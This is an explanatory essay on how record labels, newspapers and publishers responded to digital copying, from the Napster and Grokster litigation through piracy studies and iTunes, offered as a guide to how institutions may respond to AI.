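# What media industries' responses to digital disruption predict about institutions facing AI

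## What did digital technology change for music, newspapers and books?

Between the mid-1990s and the 2010s, digital technology removed most of the cost of copying and delivering recorded music, news and books. Established record labels, newspaper groups and book publishers had built their businesses around physical goods that cost money to make and move. They sued the newcomers, held back their own works, set up joint ventures, and eventually licensed the new services or built their own. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many writers have treated this history as a guide to how institutions of all kinds will handle artificial intelligence.

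### How each industry earned its money

A record label paid for recordings, promoted them and got them into shops. Its main product was the album, ten or twelve songs sold together on one disc, so a listener who wanted one song often paid for all of them. Hits covered the losses on everything else. In *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?*, María Vázquez (2025) recalls that Virgin, where she worked as a young lawyer, signed the Rolling Stones for $45 million in 1991 and expected record sales to earn it back.

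Newspapers also sold a bundle, but they had two sets of customers. Readers paid a modest price for news, sport, weather and crosswords in one package. Advertisers paid to reach those readers, and in the United States they supplied most of a typical daily's income. Classified advertisements, the small notices for jobs, cars and flats, were especially profitable because a town often had only one paper to place them in. Income from the rest of the package covered the cost of reporting, which rarely paid for itself.

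Book publishing had a simpler business model. The publisher paid the author an advance against royalties, paid for editing and printing, and sold copies to bookshops at a discount, usually taking back unsold copies. Nearly all revenue came from readers. Each title was sold separately, so there was less of a bundle to break up.

### What cheap copying did to them

*Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2019) lists five costs that digital technology lowers: the costs of searching, replicating, transporting, tracking and verifying. The list helps explain why the three industries had such different experiences.

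Replication and transport mattered most for music. Compact discs already held songs as unprotected digital data, and any home computer could turn them into small files. From 1999, the file-sharing service Napster let users send each other those files without paying. Paid downloads also split up the album, because people could now buy one song without the rest. This is called unbundling, which means selling or supplying separately what used to come as one product.

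Global recorded music revenue fell 44%, from about $26.6 billion in 1999 to $14.97 billion in 2014, according to industry figures in Nicholson's *Global Music Business Revenues Fall Below $15 Billion, According to IFPI Report* (2015). Digital sales first matched physical sales in 2014. Revenue has since recovered, reaching $31.7 billion in 2025, with 52.4% coming from paid streaming subscriptions, according to *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) from IFPI, the labels' international trade body.

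IFPI restates these figures for past years as exchange rates move, which is one reason Music Business Worldwide's *As recorded music revenues hit $31.7B globally, IFPI CEO Victoria Oakley explains* (2026) gives the 2014 low as $13.1 billion. The figures also aren't adjusted for inflation. Adjusted for US consumer prices, the 1999 total would be roughly $50 billion in 2025 dollars, so the industry has recovered from its low but is still smaller than it was in 1999.

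Easier search hurt newspapers more than free copies of their articles did. Classified advertising moved to websites, which could match sellers with buyers better than a column of small print could. Easier tracking let other companies sell advertisements aimed at particular people. Readers could also follow a link to one article and never see the rest of the paper.

Books changed later and less than music and newspapers did. A printed book had to be scanned page by page before anyone could share it, and few people enjoyed reading a novel on a computer screen. Publishers faced more pressure from Google, which scanned library collections, and Amazon, which sold e-books cheaply, than from readers sharing files. Print still brings in most of the book trade's revenue.

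Anyone who calls an industry's response to digital technology a failure has to say for whom it failed, because incumbents can lose while the public benefits. Waldfogel (2017), in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books*, accepts that near-free copying encouraged piracy and sharply cut recorded music revenue. But the same technology made it cheaper to produce, distribute and promote new work, and Waldfogel (2022), in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, finds a very large increase in new products, with large benefits for consumers.

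### The copyright rules behind the disputes

Copyright in a song gives its owner the exclusive rights to copy it, adapt it, distribute it, perform it in public and display it. The owner, or rights holder, is often a company rather than the creator. A recorded song carries two copyrights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Licensing in Music Distribution, Reproduction, and Public Performance*: one in the composition, usually owned by a music publisher, and one in the recording, usually owned by a label. A company that wants to sell downloads therefore needs permission for both.

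Fair use is the main American exception. It allows some copying without permission, and courts decide it case by case on four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* sets out:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new;
- the nature of the work, since novels and songs get more protection than factual writing;
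- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
- the effect on the market for the original.

Courts have no formula for weighing the fair use factors. They have sometimes allowed copying an entire work and sometimes forbidden copying a small but central part, so a company with a new technology may not know whether it is breaking the law until a judge rules. Vázquez notes that most civil-law countries instead have a closed list of exceptions to copyright.

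A US copyright holder can seek statutory damages, which the law sets within a range, without proving any actual loss. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* gives the range as $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, however many copies were made, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A service that infringed 10,000 works would therefore owe at least $7.5 million in the ordinary case, and could owe up to $1.5 billion if a court found that it had acted wilfully. The threat of damages that large can put a young company out of business before any court has decided whether it infringed.

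The usual way to avoid all this is to get a licence, but a radio station can't practically ask thousands of owners one at a time. In 1914 a group of music business leaders founded ASCAP, a society that collects fees for public performances, and it offered blanket licences. As the U.S. Supreme Court described it in a 1979 case, a blanket licence lets the holder perform any song in a collective's catalogue as often as it likes for a stated term, in return for a single fee that is usually a flat sum or a percentage of the holder's revenue.

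The drawback of this convenience is that competing sellers stop competing. The US government brought antitrust suits against ASCAP and its rival BMI in 1941. Both organizations settled, and a federal court in New York now sets a reasonable fee when either one and a music user cannot agree.

### The player piano and the first statutory licence

A statutory licence is a legal right to use a work without the owner's consent, open to anyone who pays a rate that a public authority sets. The first one in US copyright law came out of a dispute over player pianos, which played music from perforated rolls of paper.

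In 1902 Americans were using 70,000 to 75,000 of these machines, and manufacturers made at least a million rolls, according to evidence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). Music publishers earned most of their income from sheet music and had no clear right to payment for the rolls. The publisher White-Smith sued Apollo over two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe".

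The Aeolian Company, which made player pianos in competition with Apollo, was paying for the lawsuit. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) reconstructs the arrangement from court files and a pamphlet of the time. In 1902 Aeolian signed contracts with many of the major publishers for the right to put their songs on rolls, in case a court found that such a right existed. It then spent $50,000 on the litigation. A win for the publishers would have given Aeolian the roll rights to much of the country's popular music and left its rivals with little to play. The rivals made this point loudly at congressional hearings in June 1906. Aeolian's side replied that its contracts did not cover all popular music.

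The publishers lost in February 1908, when the Court held that a copy of a composition had to be something a person could read, and even the people who made piano rolls could not read them. The justices added that if manufacturers were using music for nothing, that was a matter for Congress.

Congress reached a compromise in the Copyright Act of 1909. The Act gave copyright owners a right over "mechanical" reproductions of their music, including phonograph records. Once they had allowed one such reproduction, they had to let anybody else make others for two cents a copy. Publishers would be paid, but they could no longer give one manufacturer exclusive rights to a song. Congress designed the licence to prevent a monopoly, not to help a struggling new technology, although the licence did that too.

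The licence long outlived the player piano. The rate stayed at two cents until the Copyright Act of 1976 raised it to 2.75 cents, and by 2015 it was 9.1 cents for a typical song. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and the Music Marketplace* cites testimony by the head of the music publishers' association that two cents in 1909 would by then have been worth more than 50 cents, which means the rate had fallen by more than four-fifths in real terms. Yet when the head of the Copyright Office proposed abolishing the licence before the 1976 Act, publishers and composers chose to keep it and accept the small increase. The *Orrin G. Hatch–Bob Goodlatte Music Modernization Act* (2018) later gave streaming and download services a blanket version, and The MLC, the collective that administers it, reports processing more than $4 billion in royalties.

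Vázquez reports that some scholars now favour the same idea for AI, a statutory licence for training models on protected works. Victoria Oakley, who runs IFPI, told Music Business Worldwide in March 2026 that the labels do not want compulsory licensing and that the market will produce the deals on its own.

### Four responses, and what counts as an institution

Incumbents responded to the player piano in most of the ways that incumbents responded to digital technology a century later. Litigation means suing the makers or users of a technology to stop it or collect payment. Delay means withholding works or postponing a new service while the old product still sells, for example by releasing an e-book months after the hardback. A licensing consortium is a body or venture that lets competing rights holders license or sell their works together; ASCAP is a lasting example. Accommodation is the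 stage at which an incumbent stops trying to block a technology and agrees to terms for its use.

Companies do not go through these responses in a fixed order, and one act can fall under two of them. A record label may sue a start-up and soon afterwards negotiate a licence with it, and it may have sued to raise the price. Accommodation differs from the other responses because the incumbent has given up on keeping the technology out.

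In this comparison, an "institution" is an organisation or organised group with an established role and settled rules for carrying it out. This includes record labels, newspapers, regulators, professions such as law and medicine, and large firms in general. Economists often reserve the word for the rules themselves, such as copyright law. Forecasters need the broader sense to apply lessons from record labels to regulators, but it groups together bodies with very different powers. Regulators, unlike record labels, cannot go bankrupt and can write rules that bind others.

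### Timeline, 1995–2026

| Year | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Newspapers | Large US newspaper groups form New Century Network, a joint online venture |
| 1995 | Newspapers | Craig Newmark starts Craigslist, at first an e-mail list |
| 1995 | Music | US Congress creates a digital performance right for sound recordings |
| 1998 | Newspapers | New Century Network closes |
| 1999 | Music | Napster opens; record labels sue it |
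| 2001 | Music | Napster shuts down its file-sharing service; the major labels' ventures MusicNet and Pressplay open |
| 2003 | Music | Apple opens the iTunes Store; US labels begin suing individual file-sharers |
| 2004 | Books | Google announces plans to scan library collections |
| 2005 | Books | Authors and publishers sue Google over the scanning |
| 2007 | Books | Amazon releases the Kindle e-reader |
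| 2008 | Music | Spotify launches in Europe |
| 2010 | Books | Apple and five large publishers agree that publishers will set e-book prices |
| 2011 | Newspapers | *The New York Times* starts charging regular online readers |
| 2012 | Books | US Justice Department sues Apple and the five publishers |
| 2014 | Music | Global recorded music revenue reaches its low point |
| 2014 | Newspapers | Google closes Google News in Spain ahead of a law requiring payment |
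| 2015 | Books | US appeals court rules that Google's book scanning is fair use |
| 2018 | Music | US Congress passes the Music Modernization Act |
| 2019 | Newspapers | European Union gives press publishers a right over online use of their articles |
| 2021 | Newspapers | Australia passes its News Media Bargaining Code |
| 2022 | AI | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Newspapers | Meta blocks news in Canada; *The New York Times* sues OpenAI and Microsoft |
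| 2024 | Music | Major labels sue the AI music companies Suno and Udio |
| 2025 | Books | Anthropic agrees to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors |
| 2025 | Music | Universal settles with Udio; Warner settles with Udio and Suno |
| 2026 | Music | IFPI reports the first year of global revenue above $30 billion |

### The "Napster lesson"

In the popular account, the labels fought Napster in court, piracy flourished anyway, and revenue recovered only when they licensed services that people liked. Vázquez gives this account and concludes that the music industry should shape AI rather than resist it. Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, made a similar case in the *Financial Times*. According to a summary in the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Napster's lessons for the AI age* (2024), she describes a "lost decade" of lawsuits that helped neither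 side and urges creative industries to accept sooner that generative AI is irreversible. Peters (2025), in *The Past is Prologue*, draws guidance from four earlier technological shocks in music.

These writers do not all direct the lesson at the same people. Harding also wants technology companies to learn from Napster's hubris and talk to creators. Michael Nash, chief digital officer of Universal Music Group, was blunter in *A battle royal is brewing over copyright and AI*, a March 2023 column in The Economist: "Don't deploy in the market and beg for forgiveness." He accepts that engaging with a new technology is better than hoping it goes away, but he sees Napster mainly as a warning to companies that copy without asking.

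Both versions depend on the claim that earlier licensing would have saved much of the lost revenue. The revenue curve alone cannot establish this, because it would look much the same if no paid service could have competed with free copies until fast connections, smartphones and cheap subscriptions had arrived. Apple's iTunes Store opened in April 2003, nearly two years after Napster shut down. Vázquez mistakenly dates the opening to 2001, the year of the shutdown, which makes the licensed alternative look as if it was already available.

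## Did suing Napster and its users work?

The record labels won most of the cases they brought over file-sharing, but people kept sharing files. Writers who disagree about whether the lawsuits "worked" often accept both facts but define success differently, as closing a service, reducing copying or raising sales. The labels needed higher sales, which closing a service does not guarantee.

### Why Napster's design made it liable

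Napster's users kept songs as MP3 files on their own computers rather than on Napster's servers. Its software sent the servers only the names of those files, and the servers combined the names from everyone online into one searchable index. When someone searched for a title, the server returned a list of matching files and then connected that person's computer to one that had the song, so that the file travelled directly from one user to the other.

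Record companies sued Napster in December 1999. In July 2000 a trial judge, Marilyn Patel, ordered Napster to stop helping users exchange the companies' songs, and the Ninth Circuit upheld most of that order in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). Napster had copied nothing itself, so the labels first had to show that its users were infringing. This was not hard, since as many as 87% of the files on offer may have been copyrighted. Napster argued that its users were making fair use of the songs by sampling music before buying it or downloading tracks they already owned on CD. The court disagreed because users were getting complete, permanent copies for free, and anyone who listed a song from their own CD was also offering it to millions of strangers.

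The labels then had to show that Napster was liable for its users' infringement. A company commits contributory infringement if it knows about the infringement and materially contributes to it, and vicarious infringement if it profits from infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. Napster's main defence to the contributory claim relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision about Sony, which had sold video recorders that some customers used to copy films. The Court held that Sony was not liable because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses.

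The Ninth Circuit accepted that Napster could not be liable merely because people could misuse its technology, and it criticised Patel for ignoring the lawful uses the system might have in future. But Sony had no contact with a video recorder after selling it, whereas Napster's servers handled every search. The labels' trade association, the RIAA, had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files. Napster could search its own index for such files and block the users offering them, but it mostly had not.

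Patel then ordered Napster to filter out the labels' songs. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, the filtering had to be 100% effective. Napster closed its file-sharing service in July 2001. It eventually settled for about $26 million and then went bankrupt, according to the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*.

### MP3.com

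MP3.com had been more careful than Napster, but losing in court cost it more. Its My.MP3.com service let customers play albums over the internet after they showed they owned the CD. The company built the service by buying thousands of CDs and copying them onto its servers without permission. The five major labels sued in January 2000. *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.* (Rakoff, 2000) held that the copying was plainly infringement and that any boost to CD sales would not excuse it.

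MP3.com paid Universal $53.4 million and received a licence, according to Pinsent Masons' *MP3.com settles with Universal for $53 million*. The four other majors had already settled for what Pinsent Masons understood to be around $20 million each, which brings the total to roughly $133 million. MP3.com had good reason to settle, because Rakoff had set statutory damages at $25,000 per CD. Even by its own count of 4,700 CDs, the company would have owed Universal about $118 million. The copyright scholars Samuelson and Wheatland point out that nobody had produced evidence of actual harm to the labels or of profit to MP3.com.

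If the goal was to get paid and set the terms for online music, suing worked very well in this case. Universal's parent company bought MP3.com in 2001.

### Networks without an index

Programmers soon wrote file-sharing software that needed no central index. Two of the most popular programs were Grokster and StreamCast's Morpheus. Grokster's network indexed files on some of its users' own computers, known as supernodes. Some versions of Morpheus's network passed search requests from one user's computer to the next. Neither company saw what people searched for or copied. The lower courts therefore held that neither was liable, since they did not know of particular infringements when they could have acted on them and had no way to supervise users.

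The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that result in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, whatever lawful uses the product has. This rule, called inducement, did not outlaw the design itself. The evidence of intent was plentiful. StreamCast had given away a Napster-compatible program to reach Napster's 50 million users, neither company had tried to filter anything, and both earned more from advertising the more people used their software.

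Seltzer records in *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* that StreamCast lost when its case returned to the trial court. But by 2005 file-sharing hardly needed companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigned against the lawsuits, reported that some networks then gave in and installed filters, and that unfiltered ones quickly overtook them (EFF, 2008). BitTorrent, which became one of the most important networks, was largely the work of one unemployed programmer.

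Litigation, then, repeatedly succeeded in closing services. Developers also learned from each of the labels' victories what to leave out of the next service, and the replacements left the labels with less to sue and nobody to license. The labels could have used Napster's index to count what people played and work out whom to pay, but the networks that replaced it had no such record.

### Suing the users

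In April 2003 a trial judge ruled for Grokster and StreamCast. The labels then turned to the people using the software, two years before the Supreme Court reversed that result. Their investigators logged on to the networks as ordinary users, looked for the labels' songs in shared folders and noted the internet addresses of the computers offering them. To get names, the RIAA at first sent internet providers subpoenas that no judge had reviewed. An appeals court stopped this in December 2003, and from January 2004 the labels sued unnamed "John Does" and asked judges to order the providers to identify them.

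The labels filed the first 261 suits on 8 September 2003. EFF counts 7,437 by the end of 2004 and 16,087 by the end of 2005. The RIAA stopped publishing monthly numbers in early 2006, so later totals are less certain, and they mix people the labels sued with people who settled after a threatening letter. When the campaign ended, EFF put the number of people targeted at more than 35,000.

Most people settled, typically for between $3,000 and $11,000, because hiring a lawyer would have cost more. From 2007 the RIAA also sent letters through universities, and students could settle on a website with a credit card. The RIAA's mistakes included suing a woman who had died months earlier. The few cases that reached a jury produced large awards. At her first trial, a jury ordered Jammie Thomas, a single mother in Minnesota, to pay $222,000 for 24 songs. The judge threw out the verdict, but an appeals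 court later reinstated the award. According to the appeal ruling by Lynch (2011), another jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum to pay $675,000, or $22,500 for each of 30 recordings.

In December 2008 the RIAA announced that it would stop suing file sharers, except the worst offenders. JURIST's *RIAA abandons lawsuits for filesharing* (2008) reported that the RIAA had preliminary agreements with internet providers to warn customers and eventually cut off those who persisted. Pending cases continued.

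The music companies later sought damages from internet providers too. In 2018 a group of them sued Cox, which had kept serving customers whom rights holders had repeatedly reported, and a jury awarded $1 billion. The Supreme Court threw out that verdict in March 2026. *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that knowing about customers' infringement is not enough to make a company contributorily liable; the company must have induced the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. The ruling undercuts part of the reasoning that defeated Napster, and the Research Service expects it to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users do.

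### Did copying fall?

The lawsuits frightened some people into sharing less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues followed more than 2,000 file-sharers through the early legal threats (*Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, 2006). Heavy sharers cut back, but plenty of music remained available on the networks. This is probably the best evidence on deterrence in the United States, because the researchers observed people's behavior instead of relying on what they reported.

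Surveys are less reliable here. The Pew Internet and American Life Project found that 29% of American internet users said they downloaded music in spring 2003, but only 14% said so at the end of the year, after the first suits. People who had just read about lawsuits against downloaders had good reason not to admit downloading to a telephone interviewer, and Pew's researchers acknowledged that publicity might have affected the answers. The market research firm NPD recorded a 14% rise in file-sharing between September and November of the same year.

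EFF reports that traffic on file-sharing networks doubled between September 2003 and June 2005, citing BigChampagne, a tracking firm whose data the labels also used. An average of 8.9 million people were connected at once in June 2005, and about 10 million in May 2006. EFF describes the 2007 average of 9.35 million as further growth, but it is lower than the May 2006 figure. NPD found that the share of the population using the networks held steady in 2007 while each user downloaded more. The number of users may therefore have levelled off towards the end of the campaign.

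None of the traffic figures show how much copying there would have been without the suits. Fast home connections were spreading throughout these years, so file-sharing could have grown even if the suits discouraged many people. Fred von Lohmann, an EFF lawyer, said in Intellectual Property Watch's *Both sides claim victory in US music industry file sharing litigation* (2008) that the suits had surely deterred some people, but that the evidence did not support the RIAA's claim of a strong deterrent. I would go a little further, because any deterrent effect was too small to stop total copying from growing for at least the first two or three years.

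### How many sales did piracy cost?

Closing every file-sharing network would have helped the labels only if people had then bought more music. In the Napster case, the labels' experts found that Napster reduced CD sales among college students, while Napster's expert, Peter Fader, concluded that it stimulated more sales than it displaced. Judge Patel preferred the labels' evidence and doubted Fader's survey, partly because Fader had done little to supervise it. But college students were unusually keen users of Napster, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the whole market.

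File-sharing's effect on sales is hard to measure because people who love music tend both to download more and to buy more. Carrier, whose own study is discussed below, argues against the labels by citing a survey which found that American file-sharers bought 30% more digital music than other people. That could be true even if each of them would have bought still more without file-sharing.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf tried to avoid this problem in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (2007). They needed something that changed how much Americans downloaded but not how much they wanted the music, so they used German school holidays. When German teenagers were at home, more of them shared files online, which should have made downloading easier in the United States. The researchers matched about 1.75 million downloads over 17 weeks in late 2002 with the American sales of 680 albums. They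 could not distinguish the effect of downloads on sales from zero.

The economist Stan Liebowitz spent years attacking this result. He doubted that German holidays had much effect on downloading by Americans, who had so many other people to download from. If the holidays hardly mattered, the method could not detect an effect on sales even if there was one. He also objected that Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf would not share their download data, so nobody could check the main calculation. They defended their findings in 2016. I think the secrecy is the more serious objection, because the result is surprising and rests on that one dataset.

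Most other published studies find that piracy did reduce sales, though they disagree widely about the size of the effect:

- Rob and Waldfogel (2006), who surveyed American college students, estimated that each album a student downloaded cost about a fifth of an album sale, and possibly much more.
- Zentner (2006), using a survey of European consumers, estimated that file-sharing made people 30% less likely to buy music.
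- Hong (2013) compared American households' spending before and after Napster appeared and attributed about 20% of the fall in music sales in the Napster period to file-sharing.
- Liebowitz (2016), reviewing the literature, concluded that file-sharing could account for the entire decline in sales.

The estimates cover different people and years, so they need not all conflict. Hong's figure, for instance, covers a short period when many households still had slow connections. But respectable estimates of how much of the long fall in global revenue was due to piracy range from almost none of it to all of it.

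### What happened when governments raised the risk

Two European laws offer a more direct test of enforcement, because each took effect in one country but not in its neighbours. In April 2009 Sweden made it easier for rights holders to identify who was behind an internet address. Adermon and Liang, in *Piracy and Music Sales* (2014), compared Sweden with Norway and Finland. Internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. After that the effects almost disappeared, and the researchers thought weak enforcement was the likely reason.

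A 2009 French law known as HADOPI created an agency to warn suspected pirates, who could be disconnected from the internet after a third offence. Danaher and colleagues (2014) compared French sales on Apple's iTunes Store with sales in five other European countries. They estimated that the law raised sales of songs by 22.5% and of albums by 25%. Sales began to rise while the French were still debating the law, more than a year before the agency sent its first warning, so if the law caused the rise, much of the effect must have come from publicity. Arnold and colleagues (2014) surveyed about 2,000 French internet users and found no sign that the law had deterred piracy.

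The Swedish result counts against both sides of the American argument. Sales could hardly have jumped as much as they did if piracy had been harmless, and they would not have fallen back if a frightening law were enough by itself. People seem to have responded to the risk of being caught until they learned how small it was. The risk was always small in the United States. Pew estimated that more than 20 million Americans were using file-sharing software in early 2004. By that estimate, the labels' lawyers contacted fewer than one in 500 users over the entire five years.

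### Did winning make the labels worse at licensing?

Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms in 2011 and 2012. According to *Carrier (2012)*, an entry in the Copyright Evidence catalogue of research, he concluded that the Napster ruling discouraged negotiation, reduced innovation and left digital music a "wasteland" for venture capital.

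The argument is that victory persuaded the labels they could eliminate the problem through lawsuits, so they saw less need to compromise. Interviewees quoted in Carrier's follow-up article, *Copyright and Innovation* (2013), say labels demanded advances and guarantees so large that start-ups failed, and raised their price whenever a service began to make money. Some companies had designed their services to comply with the Napster ruling but still made no progress with the labels. One could block close to 100% of the files the labels named, but the RIAA refused to let it have any of their music.

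Investors also had reasons to stay away. The labels had sued Hummer Winblad, the venture capital firm that backed Napster. Some of the executives Carrier spoke to had faced threats of personal liability, and one recalled a remark that it was too bad about the children who would want to go to college.

Steven Marks, the RIAA's general counsel, replied in *Debunking the "Stifling Innovation" Myth* that there were more than 500 licensed music services, ten times as many as a decade earlier, and that American digital revenue exceeded $4 billion in 2012. He also wrote that venture investment in media and entertainment grew by more than 50% after the Grokster ruling. But his footnote shows that the sector's share of all venture investment rose by that much, from 4.6% to 7.1%, while the dollar amount rose about 40% between 2004 and 2012.

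Carrier answered that the category was far too broad because it included televisions, games and sports facilities. Marks said investors had put $1 billion into music companies in 2011 and 2012, but that was after the "lost decade" Carrier was describing. I think Carrier has the better argument, because a healthy market in 2012 is compatible with ten years of delay, and Marks offers no figures for digital music in the years right after 2001.

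Marks is more convincing about what would have happened if Napster had won. Carrier's interviewees believed that losing would have forced the labels to make a deal. But Napster had fought the case so that it would not need licences, and Marks asks why it would have paid for them after winning. Carrier points to terms the two sides had discussed, including an upfront payment and a monthly fee for each user. But Napster discussed those terms under the threat of ruinous damages, and it made its best-known offer, $1 billion over five years, in February 2001, about a week after it lost the appeal. Neither Marks nor Carrier dwells on the possibility that Congress might have created a statutory licence that paid the labels, as it did for music publishers after the piano-roll case.

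Randal Picker of the University of Chicago criticized Carrier's study for a different reason. In a comment also titled *Copyright and Innovation*, he wrote that everyone already knows copyright affects innovation, and that the study had little to offer on the hard part, which is saying what the rules should be. Carrier replied that a finely balanced standard would mostly help whoever could afford to argue about it longest, and quoted a label official who admitted to defending "the most aggressive interpretation" of unclear law. Carrier would start by reforming statutory damages and personal liability, which do the most to scare off small companies. This seems a sensible place to start, and it doesn't require knowing what Napster would have done.

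### What the interviews can show

Marks was too quick to dismiss Carrier's evidence as anonymous assertion. Carrier sent all 31 participants the quotations he planned to use. Of these, 28 approved or slightly corrected theirs, and the law review checked the other three against recordings. He also named some participants, including Hilary Rosen, who headed the RIAA during the Napster case. Executives who admit their own side behaved badly deserve more weight than disappointed founders who blame the labels, but the quotations carry no names, so readers often can't tell which group they are reading.

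The larger problem is how much the interviewees could know. People who sat in the negotiations can describe how the labels bargained, and I see no strong reason to doubt the general picture of companies that used lawsuits to get better terms. But they were speaking more than ten years later, when everybody knew that streaming had arrived and CD sales had collapsed, and hindsight makes it easy to remember the deal that would have saved the industry. Many of them also had an interest in blaming the courts. A Google Research Award paid for the work, according to *Innovation trumped by copyright law* (2012), and Google was itself fighting copyright suits at the time.

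Interviews are weakest as evidence of how the Napster ruling affected investment. Carrier called the ruling a natural experiment, but he had no comparison group, and the ruling coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom. American venture investment fell by well over half between 2000 and 2002, including in industries that had no contact with the RIAA. A founder who couldn't raise money in 2001 may have sincerely but wrongly blamed the ruling.

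Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt and sides with Carrier, suggested a better comparison in *When You Let Incumbents Veto Innovation, You Get Less Innovation*. In 2008 an appeals court allowed the cable company Cablevision to store customers' recordings on its own servers. The economist Josh Lerner compared venture investment in the United States and Europe before and after the decision, and estimated that the decision brought American cloud computing companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years. Lerner's study at least has a comparison group, although American cloud computing had other reasons to grow quickly in those years. Comparing digital music with other internet businesses from 1999 onwards in a similar way would test Carrier's claim much better than more interviews would, but neither he nor Marks did so in their exchange.

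## Why did the record labels' own services fail where Apple and Spotify succeeded?

The major labels opened two online music subscription services, pressplay and MusicNet, in December 2001, five months after Napster closed its file-sharing service, but hardly anyone wanted them. Apple opened its store sixteen months later with music from the same labels and, according to Sound & Vision's *Flashback 2003* (2016), sold a million songs in the first week.

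### Two services, neither with all the music

The Department of Justice's *Statement by Assistant Attorney General R. Hewitt Pate* (2003) describes what each service offered when it opened:

| | pressplay | MusicNet |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Sony, Universal | Warner, EMI, BMG and the internet media company RealNetworks |
| Major labels included | Sony, Universal, EMI | Warner, EMI, BMG |
| Major labels missing | Warner, BMG | Sony, Universal |
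| What subscribers could do | Stream songs and make tethered downloads; top-tier subscribers could also keep a limited number of songs | Stream songs and make tethered downloads |

A listener who wanted all the majors' music had to pay for both services. Anyone who paid for one had to know which label a singer recorded for, and few people do.

A tethered download was a file that played only on the subscriber's computer and only through the service. Subscribers could not burn it to a CD or copy it to a portable player. Napster's users had been getting files for free, without any of these limits.

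The labels' services failed partly because of timing. They rented music much as Spotify does now, when paying subscribers get streams and downloads that play only in its app. But Spotify's subscribers carry the app on their phones, whereas the downloads of 2001 were stuck on a desktop computer. The missing catalogues and the ban on portable players were the labels' own choices, though, and a company that still earned nearly all its money from CDs had an obvious reason to make them.

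### The antitrust inquiry

The Justice Department opened an inquiry in the summer of 2001, before either of the labels' services had a subscriber. The major labels owned the recordings behind more than 80% of the music sold in the United States. Investigators worried that labels in a joint venture would jointly set the terms they offered to independent services, or at least learn each other's terms.

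They also worried that the labels would use the ventures to slow the move to online music. Artists needed a major label largely because it could promote and distribute their records. If the internet let a small company do that cheaply, the majors stood to lose, and by going online together they could control the pace of the change.

The Department closed the inquiry on 23 December 2003 and said it had found no evidence of harm to competition or consumers. The labels' licences to outsiders varied significantly, and the ventures' safeguards against sharing confidential information appeared to have worked. The Department conceded that the poor services of December 2001 gave the second theory "some support", but rejected it because both services had improved and at least five companies were now selling single songs from broad collections. Sony and Universal had also sold pressplay to Roxio, a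 maker of CD-burning software, which bought the Napster name and relaunched the service as Napster 2.0.

Harry First, a law professor, thought the Department had examined the wrong thing. In *Online Music Joint Ventures* (2004), he argued that forming the ventures was anticompetitive however they handled licences, because selling jointly brought only modest savings. He thought the right remedy was to break up the ventures or make the labels sell their stakes. He credited piracy for the competition of 2003, and thought the online market would probably have looked quite different if the labels had managed to suppress file-sharing. His later chapter, *Online Music* (2005), warned more generally against letting the producers of something essential jointly control how it reaches customers.

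Music buyers also sued the labels over the ventures in *Starr v. Sony BMG*. A law review comment on the case, *Copyright Cartels or Legitimate Joint Ventures*, accepted that the labels' conduct looked anticompetitive. It still favoured the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harms instead of condemning it automatically.

First and the Department largely addressed different dates. The Department asked whether the ventures were doing harm in late 2003, when Apple's store had been open for eight months, while First asked whether the labels should have been allowed to form them in 2001. The Department's reasoning is weakest on the two years in between, because a service that improved in 2003 could still have held back the market in 2002. First's argument also has a gap. Even if the ventures had been banned, each label could have refused on its own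 to license newcomers, so a decent store might not have appeared any sooner.

### What Apple changed

Apple's store opened on 28 April 2003 with more than 200,000 songs from all five majors. Apple charged 99 cents a song and required no subscription (Apple, 2003). Buyers could burn their songs to any number of CDs, copy them to any number of iPods and play them on up to three Macs. The files carried copy protection, which Apple later dropped, but most buyers would rarely have run into its limits.

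The labels risked little by agreeing, because at first the store worked only for people with a Mac and an American billing address, and Macs made up a few per cent of personal computers.

Apple also had a different reason to sell music, because it sold portable players. *iTunes Music Store Hits Five Million Downloads* (2003) reported that Apple expected to ship its millionth iPod that week. Downloads that people couldn't move off their computers would have been useless to Apple, so it pushed for customers to be able to transfer their songs, which the labels' ventures had not allowed.

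Apple's *iTunes Celebrates Its First Anniversary; Over 70 Million Songs Purchased* (2004) put the store's share of legal downloads above 70%. Several rivals also offered music from all five major labels, and most of these rivals no longer belonged to the labels. Independence from the labels and a full catalogue were therefore not enough to match Apple, which also made the player that people wanted.

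The money was small for the labels, though. Apple sold seventy million songs at 99 cents in its first year, which comes to about $69 million, less than half of one per cent of American retail sales of recorded music in 1999. Those sales were roughly $15 billion, based on a report in Fortune (2017) that sales of $7.7 billion in 2016 were half the 1999 level.

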